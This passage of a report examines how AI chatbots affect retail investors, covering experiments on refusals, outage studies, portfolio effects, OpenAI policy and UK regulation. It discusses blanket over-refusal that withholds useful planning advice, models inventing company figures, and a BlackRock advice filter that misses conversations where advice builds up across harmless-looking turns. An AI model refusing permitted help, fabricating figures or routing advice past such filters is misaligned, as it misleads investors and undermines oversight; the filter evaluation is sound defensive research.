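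The closest later evidence from finance is about a conflict-of-interest warning. In one version of the fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot as a bank's and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. The chatbot was just as persuasive. The disclosure cast doubt on the adviser's motives, not its knowledge, so this version did not test the effect of "I'm not sure". But the result suggests that a disclaimer can accompany confident advice without making it less persuasive.

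A hedge may make people less certain without changing what they do. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their spending with an AI assistant. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty largely unchanged. To test whether a hedge protects investors, researchers would therefore have to record what people buy as well as how sure they feel.

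### Reactions to refusals

People tend to dislike bare refusals. In their review of earlier work, Li and colleagues report that Wester and colleagues (2024) found that users considered short denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that inform or redirect. Li and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2025; a different group from the Zheng who tested stock and bond choices). In that experiment, people viewed direct, unexplained refusals more negatively than replies that gave safe general information and withheld the harmful details.

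These results are about what people think of a refusal, which may differ from what they do after it. An investor could resent a blunt refusal and still not trade the share. Another could miss a refusal inside a helpful-sounding reply, as Tang and colleagues' interviews suggested. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason given for a refusal may influence whether people change their behaviour, distrust the model or rephrase the request, but they did not test this on users.

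Few of these experiments involved an investment decision, and none of those that did tested an admission of ignorance.

| Experiment | What participants did | Investment decision? | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Ranked companies for an imaginary investor | Yes | The chatbot's knowledge of the investor, and its personality |
| Greubel and colleagues | Chose between two virtual funds | Yes | The fund promoted, the adviser and the disclosure |
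| Ross and colleagues | Rated financial beliefs | No | Whether the chatbot tried to correct them |
| Gorodnichenko and Heil | Reported beliefs and spending | Mostly household spending | Inflation information and an AI conversation |
| Kim and colleagues | Answered medical questions | No | The wording of doubt |
| Wester and colleagues; Zheng and colleagues | Judged refusals | No | The style of refusal |

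### What investors ask for

In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.7 million stock-related queries sent to one of China's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. Users were more likely to stay with the platform after concise answers that contained a trading signal in the right direction. They were less likely to stay after longer answers or those with many references, according to HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*, a summary by two of the researchers.

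This finding gives providers a commercial reason to avoid answering "I do not know", which is concise but contains no trading signal. References, which would let a careful investor check an answer, also seem to put users off. However, Ecker and colleagues do not report how users reacted to abstentions, and people may have stopped using the platform for other reasons.

The preference for signals that proved accurate seems to conflict with the finding that people cannot recognise good advice. One possible explanation is that users of a real platform can see how the share price moves after a signal, whereas Takayanagi and colleagues' participants had only the conversation to judge by. But a price rise after a BUY signal may be luck, and by then the person may already have bought.

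About 78% of the queries involved combining or interpreting information, for example to explain an event or compare companies, while only 3.3% asked for a summary. Users also picked up terms from the answers. If an early answer mentioned a measure such as return on equity, their later questions were more likely to mention it too. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the users became better investors. A chatbot that explained which facts it was missing might similarly teach people what to look for, although nobody has tested that.

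American investors also use chatbots mainly for research. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors (people who invest their own money). Nearly half already used generative AI, chiefly to gather and interpret information.

### Whether demand is highest where models know least

Writers about stocks seem to turn to AI most when they have little other information. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, studied articles on Seeking Alpha, an investment site whose editors review submissions, and posts on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum without such review. They estimated the probability that AI had written each text, using detection software that was 98% accurate on a test set of finance articles and posts.

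Seeking Alpha authors were 22% more likely to use AI when writing about a company they had not covered in the previous six months. They also used it more when a company had little analyst or news coverage. Such companies are often small, and in the revenue and share-price tests, models had less information about small companies. People may therefore want an AI's help most when "I do not know" would be most justified.

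But this evidence is indirect, because an author who uses AI to draft an article is not asking it whether to buy a stock. On WallStreetBets, AI use was unrelated to how much information was available, but it was 44% to 55% higher after periods of heavy buying by small investors. The Chinese queries also rose and fell with media coverage, which suggests that many investors ask about companies already in the news.

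Both patterns could hold. Famous companies may attract most of the questions, while people asking about obscure companies depend more on the chatbot's answer. Ecker and colleagues found some support for the second part. Favourable forecasts from a company's managers prompted fewer extra queries when the forecasts were longer or covered more topics. When a company explains less, people seem to ask AI for the missing information.

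AI-assisted analysis was not always poor. On Seeking Alpha, very bullish articles written with AI preceded gains of 0.35% over the next week, and the gains did not reverse. On WallStreetBets, AI posts preceded greater volatility and 44% higher odds of an extreme, lottery-like price jump in the next week. Seeking Alpha's writers are often knowledgeable and its editors check their work, while a person using a chatbot alone usually has neither that knowledge nor an editor.

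Someone who leaves a chatbot after a refusal and turns to WallStreetBets for a human opinion could still end up reading AI-written text. By the end of 2024, the average estimated probability that AI had written a post on the forum was 7.1%.

### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, when investors could get no answer from it at all. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during the outages, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng works.

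A larger study, *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), compared small investors' trades in 2,340 US stocks during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with their trades at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, their trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The decline persisted when the analysis left out days with company news or major economic announcements, so those events probably do not explain it.

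Most trading went on without ChatGPT. How many of its users stopped depends on how many trades it normally influences:

fall in trading = share of trades that normally involve ChatGPT × share of those that do not happen

Nobody knows what share of retail trades ChatGPT normally plays a part in. If the share is 40%, a 5.6% fall in trades means that 14% of the trades involving ChatGPT did not happen. If it is 10%, 56% did not happen. Some investors may also have switched to another chatbot or postponed the trade by an hour, and the comparison cannot separate these responses from a decision not to trade.

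An outage also differs from an abstention because it stops answers about every company and implies nothing about any of them. "I do not know enough about this company" applies to one company, and the investor can immediately ask about another. An abstention might prevent more purchases of that stock than an outage would, because it serves as a warning, or it might move the money to a stock the chatbot does recommend.

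The stocks in the 2026 study also had to have enough retail trading to measure. The filters removed nearly half of the original 4,201 stocks, probably including many of the small, rarely traded companies that models have the least information about.

### Were the missing trades good or bad?

Whether a fall in trading protects anyone depends on which trades disappear. Cheng and colleagues think ChatGPT helped people trade on real information. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), reports that trading fell more during ChatGPT outages for companies with fresh news, and that prices moved less sharply during outages, "consistent with reduced informed trading". They also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

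Other evidence suggests that small investors gained from access to ChatGPT. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes how researchers used ChatGPT to measure the tone of 19 years of earnings calls. The calls average about 7,000 words, which few ordinary investors will read. Retail investors' trades tended to match that tone, but the match almost vanished during ChatGPT outages, so people had apparently been using the chatbot to digest the calls.

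The 2026 outage study reaches a more negative conclusion, arguing that ChatGPT gives many people similar views and makes them overreact together. When ChatGPT was available, stocks that retail investors sold heavily fell further over the next few minutes, then recovered within days. This pattern of overreaction weakened or disappeared during outages. Volatility was also 9% lower during outages, and the part of it shared across the whole market was 27.5% lower.

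These accounts are partly compatible. Cheng and colleagues studied all trading, and the effect was stronger for companies with more short-term institutional owners, so professionals may have done much of the informed trading. But the evidence of overreaction comes from small investors.

The overreaction result applies only to selling, so it is less relevant to a person deciding whether to buy. Retail buying with ChatGPT available showed no such reversal. Heavier buying during outages was linked to lower returns three days later, which would be consistent with people buying worse without the chatbot. This is weak evidence, because the result was no longer statistically significant after five days and is one of many that the study reports. Still, it does not support the idea that people buy more wisely when ChatGPT is unavailable.

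Neither study had access to conversations or individual accounts. The studies show that the service affects overall trading, but not whether any particular answer helped or harmed the person who received it.

### The benefits lost by refusing

A chatbot that refused all investment questions would withhold useful advice along with bad stock picks. The best evidence comes from *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026), which linked people's prompts and the AI's replies to their trades and holdings. Its data come from Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024.

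Investors began using the assistant at different times. Baldinger therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how adopters' portfolios changed after they started using the assistant with how non-adopters' portfolios changed over the same period. Adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. An index fund holds many companies, so one company's collapse does little damage.

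The shift reduced investors' "return loss", the expected return they give up by diversifying too little for the risk they take. The average reduction was 0.43 percentage points, or $430 on a $100,000 portfolio. For the least diversified portfolios, it was 1.01 percentage points, or $1,010.

These are gains in expected returns, calculated from the portfolios' diversification, and actual returns could differ. People also chose when to adopt the assistant, and some may have done so because they already planned to reorganise their savings, in which case part of the shift would have happened anyway.

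The effect may be smaller for an ordinary chatbot that has no information about the person's finances. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) attributes the shift to personalisation and notes that the data cover users' linked accounts at several institutions. A chatbot without those links might not detect that half of someone's savings are in one share unless the person mentions it.

Baldinger's results are about what people did, while Choukhmane and colleagues examined the advice itself. They had 1,000 American adults write prompts about their finances and simulated what would happen if similar people followed GPT-5.2's replies throughout their lives. Virtually everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Nearly all invested in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds, and reduced the share they held in stocks after age 45. These choices broadly match the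 recommendations of economists' standard theory of saving over a lifetime.

The advice also had flaws. It relied on simple rules and round numbers, and it told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. Men and women received different advice on how much to hold in stocks, and about a third of that gap remained when the prompts were identical except for the stated gender. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar overall results.

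The simulation assumes that people follow every recommendation for decades, which most people probably would not do. But Baldinger's data suggest that some investors move in the recommended direction, at least over the first two years.

### Planning advice and single-stock calls

Much of the benefit in both studies came from moving people away from individual companies and towards diversified funds. A chatbot could give that advice even if it declined every question about whether to buy a particular share, so neither study is an argument for recommending obscure stocks.

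General planning advice requires different knowledge from a stock recommendation. Many books and articles explain the case for spreading savings across many companies, so a model is likely to have learned it well, and it doesn't depend on last year's revenue at a small manufacturer. The model mostly needs facts about the person, such as their debts and when they will need the money, and it can ask for those. To recommend a single stock, it needs accurate facts about the company and some reason to think the market has mispriced the shares, and the person asking usually cannot supply either.

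Suppose someone wants to put $5,000 of their $8,000 in savings into the $40 million company. The chatbot can say it does not know enough to judge the shares and still warn that one bad year could wipe out most of the person's savings, a warning that is sound whether the company turns out to be good or bad.

Adding general advice to a refusal also makes refusing more worthwhile. With the earlier stakes, the threshold for recommending a share was 0.6 if people did nothing after a refusal. If the advice earns them $2 on average, the threshold rises to (15 + 2)/25, or 0.68, because a stock pick now has to earn more than that on average to be the better answer.

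Explaining company information falls between planning and recommending. A person may need help with a 7,000-word earnings call, and the outage studies suggest that many investors use ChatGPT for this. A model can explain the call without rating the stock a BUY, and the user can check the explanation against the transcript. But an explanation can become a recommendation, and the chatbot that discussed misconceptions without correcting them shows that a neutral conversation can still be harmful. If the person has already decided to buy, the chatbot would have to say plainly what the transcript leaves out.

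### From "do not know" to the next trade

None of these studies tracks what investors trade after a chatbot says "I do not know," and as of December 2026 no other published study appears to have done so. Baldinger's data could make such a study possible because they include both the chatbot's replies and the investors' trades. A researcher could find conversations in which the assistant declined to judge a named company, then check whether the person bought its shares within the next month, bought something else or bought nothing.

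Simply comparing people who were told "I do not know" with people who received an answer would be misleading, because those who ask about obscure companies may enjoy risk more than those who ask about Apple, and would behave differently even if both got the same reply. An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning replies to people who ask about the same company. One group would see only "I do not know enough about this company", a second would see the same words with a list of the missing facts, and a third would get a hedged opinion.

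The researchers would also need to measure more than whether people bought the stock. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, separately measures whether people revise their choice, whether they move towards the recommendation and how far they move. After a refusal, the equivalent measures would be whether people drop the planned purchase, what they do with the money and which source they consult next.

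If 20% of people bought the shares after a bare refusal and 15% did after a refusal that listed the missing facts, the experiment would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if most participants never intended to buy.

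## Refusals set by company policy and by regulators

A chatbot may decline to recommend a stock because of a rule set by the model's developer, by a bank that has built a product on the model, or by the law that the bank must follow. These rules mostly concern who gives the advice and how personal it is, so a refusal based on them is not evidence that the chatbot lacks information about the company.

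### OpenAI's rule on tailored advice

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, ban customers from "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also ban customers from automating high-stakes financial actions without human review.

The advice rule does not mention investments, so it covers a stock recommendation only if the law requires a licence to give one. It also applies to people who offer tools to others, so it does not appear to forbid someone from asking ChatGPT whether to buy a stock with their own savings.

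OpenAI describes how its models should reply in a separate document, the Model Spec (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). One version included the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under that rule, a model could explain a company's accounts but should not give advice that only a licensed adviser may give.

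OpenAI also warns against too much caution. It says it updates its usage policies partly to keep them from being "overly restrictive". When it announced a revised Model Spec, it wrote that AI should let people explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions".

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats a model's own errors and harmful instructions as separate risks. A model should express uncertainty to reduce the harm from its errors, and it should refuse harmful instructions or give only the safe part of an answer. The main danger in a question about an obscure company is a wrong answer, so by this reasoning the model should tell the person what it doesn't know instead of citing a rule.

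OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers about legal advice to shift liability to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. A financial disclaimer written for that purpose would be the same for every stock, whether or not the model had any information about the company.

### The October 2025 reports about ChatGPT

In autumn 2025, several outlets reported that ChatGPT would stop giving financial advice. The Post Millennial's *ChatGPT can no longer give health legal advice*, citing Business Insider, reported that from 29 October ChatGPT would no longer offer tailored medical, legal or financial advice. CLEAR's *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing* also interpreted the new policy as ruling out investment strategies.

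OpenAI's own text does not support these reports. A copy of its *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025, more than three weeks before the 29 October update, already contained the sentence they were based on. That sentence banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. It gave legal and medical advice as examples and did not mention financial advice. OpenAI's changelog describes the update as creating one set of policies for all its products and does not mention any change in what ChatGPT would answer.

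The law firm Baker Donelson reached a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, telling clients that users could still ask for financial advice and that the changes were essentially an attempt to limit liability. ChatGPT's later behaviour is consistent with this. In the Spanish regulator's study, it continued to rate all 35 companies in Spain's main share index every month until January 2026.

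### How an investment-advice filter works

Financial firms have legal duties that a general-purpose chatbot's developer may not have, so they may add a filter that detects investment advice. Li, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Between the Lines*, tested one at the asset manager BlackRock. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who sorted refusals by their stated reasons.)

The filter is a second language model that reads the whole conversation and labels it "fail" if the user seeks investment advice or the assistant gives it, and "pass" otherwise. Product recommendations count as advice under its instructions, but general financial concepts, market trends and educational content do not. A firm could then block any reply that turned a conversation from "pass" to "fail".

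Advice can build up in two ways. In a "sequential" conversation, the user's questions become more direct until the last one asks for a recommendation. In a "contextual" conversation, each question and answer looks harmless, but together they imply what the user should do.

Few real conversations with expert labels exist, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write artificial ones. They varied the user's financial knowledge and risk tolerance, the type of investment, and whether the advice concerned a product, a strategy or timing. For each pattern and label they generated 300 conversations, half with five turns and half with ten. About a sixth of the data came from a harder procedure, in which one model tried to draw advice out of another. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reference labels.

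The researchers measured recall, the share of conversations containing advice that the judge caught. They tested the judge with no examples, with six random examples, and with the six examples most similar to the conversation.

| Examples given to the judge | Sequential, short | Sequential, long | Contextual, short | Contextual, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Six at random | 95% | 90% | 63% | 75% |
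| Six most similar | 92% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

Without examples, the judge missed more than half of the long contextual conversations and was often highly confident when wrong. With similar examples, its recall on these conversations doubled, but it still missed about one in six.

Recall does not measure false alarms, so a filter that blocked every conversation would score 100%. Li and colleagues chose recall because failing to flag advice is worse for a firm than flagging a harmless conversation. For a person who only wants a term explained, however, the false alarm is worse.

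Some of the labels are also debatable, because a model assigned them and no lawyer checked them. In one contextual example, the assistant explains bond yields, credit risk and diversification without naming a product or suggesting a purchase. Under the judge's instructions, such general education is not advice. A filter tuned to catch this conversation could also block basic explanations that would help a beginner.

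### Why the filter treats known and unknown companies alike

Neither the filter's instructions nor the categories used to generate the conversations distinguish companies by size or by what the model knows about them. The stock category groups "tech giants or emerging firms" together. "Should I buy Apple?" and the same question about a $40 million company would therefore probably both get "fail".

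If the person instead asks for each company's revenue last year, both conversations should get "pass", because a revenue figure is not advice, even if the model invents the one for the small company. The filter could therefore block a BUY but let through a false figure that the person then relies on in deciding to buy.

Getting past the filter doesn't make a recommendation more trustworthy. Suppose the model would otherwise answer every question, and the filter misses 8% of requests for advice, whether or not the model has reliable information about the company. Then *a* and *b* in the earlier formula are both 0.08, so their ratio is 1. If the model has reliable information about 10% of small companies, a recommendation that gets through still has only a 10% chance of being about one of them.

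Legal definitions of investment advice also focus on personal recommendations. In the United States, according to Li and colleagues, investment advice and recommendations typically involve a personalised call to buy, sell or hold particular securities. The SEC regulates advice, and FINRA regulates brokers' recommendations. EU law likewise defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about transactions in financial instruments. None of these definitions depends on how much the adviser knows about the company.

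A rule that restricts chatbot advice according to how personal it is can block better-supported advice than it allows. "You have credit-card debt, so pay that off before you buy this share" is more personal than "BUY", but it is probably much better supported.

### What young investors believe about AI

Disclaimers are a milder alternative to refusals, and their value depends on what people already know. On 24 July 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% trusted AI tools, 47% trusted television and radio, and 29% trusted social media influencers.

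| Belief | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wrongly believe that AI-generated financial information is regulated | 44% |
| Wrongly expect official compensation or redress if AI advice goes wrong | 32% |
| Believe it is fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output | 38% |
| Know that AI can give inaccurate information | 73% |
| Understand the need to check the sources an AI cites | 86% |

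The 38% figure measures an attitude, so it does not show how many people would invest this way. But it suggests that awareness of the risk is not enough. If all the percentages refer to the same people, at least 24% (86 + 38 − 100) understand the need to check sources and also think it is fine to rely on AI output alone.

Most of these investors already know that "AI can make mistakes", so that common warning would add little. The warning "No regulator oversees this chatbot, and you will not get compensation" would correct two widespread errors. Neither warning would help someone decide whether to trust a BUY on Apple more than one on a tiny company. For that, the chatbot would need to give a specific warning, such as "I have no reliable sales figures for this company", and only when it was true.

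Even an accurate disclaimer may not change what people do, as the conflict-of-interest warning in the fund experiment suggests.

### The Mills Review and the call for disclaimers

The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although it says that a tool built to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance commissioned by the FCA's board, warned that general-purpose tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight.

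The review draws on an April 2026 survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers. Only about two in five correctly identified how protected they would be if they used a general-purpose AI tool for financial advice. Mills also reports that about 26% trusted AI to admit when it doesn't know something, to avoid misleading them, or both. Someone who expects a chatbot to admit ignorance may take a confident BUY as a sign that it knows the company, and a standard disclaimer would not correct that impression.

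Mills's first recommendation is to "secure and adapt" the boundary of regulation. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) describes this as reviewing general-purpose models within three to six months, without extending regulation to them now. According to PwC, it also includes considering new powers for the FCA.

The FCA has so far responded by asking for clearer labels. In her October 2026 speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, as quoted in EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA set no deadline.

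A consistent disclaimer is easy for users to recognise and for a regulator to check. But if it is identical for every company, it is no better than a blanket refusal at showing how much information the model has about each one. The word "proportionate" might allow stronger warnings for companies the model has less information about, though the FCA has not asked for them.

Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, confirmed to the trade publication Professional Adviser that the regulator is not seeking new laws on AI (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). The lawyer Gareth Fatchett thinks existing law may already apply. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he argues that the FCA's view that users of general-purpose AI do not receive regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny". If these users do receive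 regulated advice, developers would have a much stronger reason to make their chatbots refuse to recommend stocks.

### Blanket refusal or knowledge-based abstention

A blanket refusal to recommend stocks is predictable and easy to audit. An auditor could ask whether to buy stock in each of 300 randomly chosen companies and count any recommendation as a failure. With no failures, the auditor could be 95% confident that the failure rate for such questions was below about 1%. Auditing abstention takes much more work, because the auditor must also find out which companies the model has information about. The 300-question audit would still miss advice that emerges over several turns, which was also the hardest kind for the BlackRock filter to catch.

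Refusing every request can also do better than letting a model choose badly when to say "I do not know." In the earlier invented example, the model's answers on small and large companies lost $50 overall, whereas a ban on all recommendations would have lost nothing.

Stopping a false claim early also helps because, as Mills notes, misinformation can keep influencing decisions even after someone has corrected it. Debt advisers told the Mills Review that they had to steer people back to a safer course after general-purpose AI gave them incorrect information.

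The case against a refusal rule is strongest when the rule covers all financial questions. Only 9% of people in the UK receive financial advice in a given year, according to the Mills Review, so telling users to "speak to a financial adviser" may not help many of the rest. Such a rule would also block the planning advice that appears to help people diversify. A narrower ban on BUY and SELL calls would leave that advice available, and it would probably withhold little of value because the evidence for those calls is so weak.

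Even under a narrow ban, a chatbot's refusal doesn't show whether it knows much about the $40 million company. Someone who reads "I can't recommend individual stocks" may assume that the chatbot knows the company well and would have said BUY if the rules allowed it. They may then ask for the company's sales and trust an invented answer.

A chatbot could follow a ban on stock recommendations and still tell users when it lacks reliable information. It could say, "I don't recommend individual stocks, and I also have no reliable figures for this company." An auditor could check that the chatbot follows the ban by looking for recommendations in its answers. To check the statement about missing figures, the auditor would have to compare the chatbot's answers with the company's accounts, and check that it does not say the same thing about companies for which it does have reliable figures.
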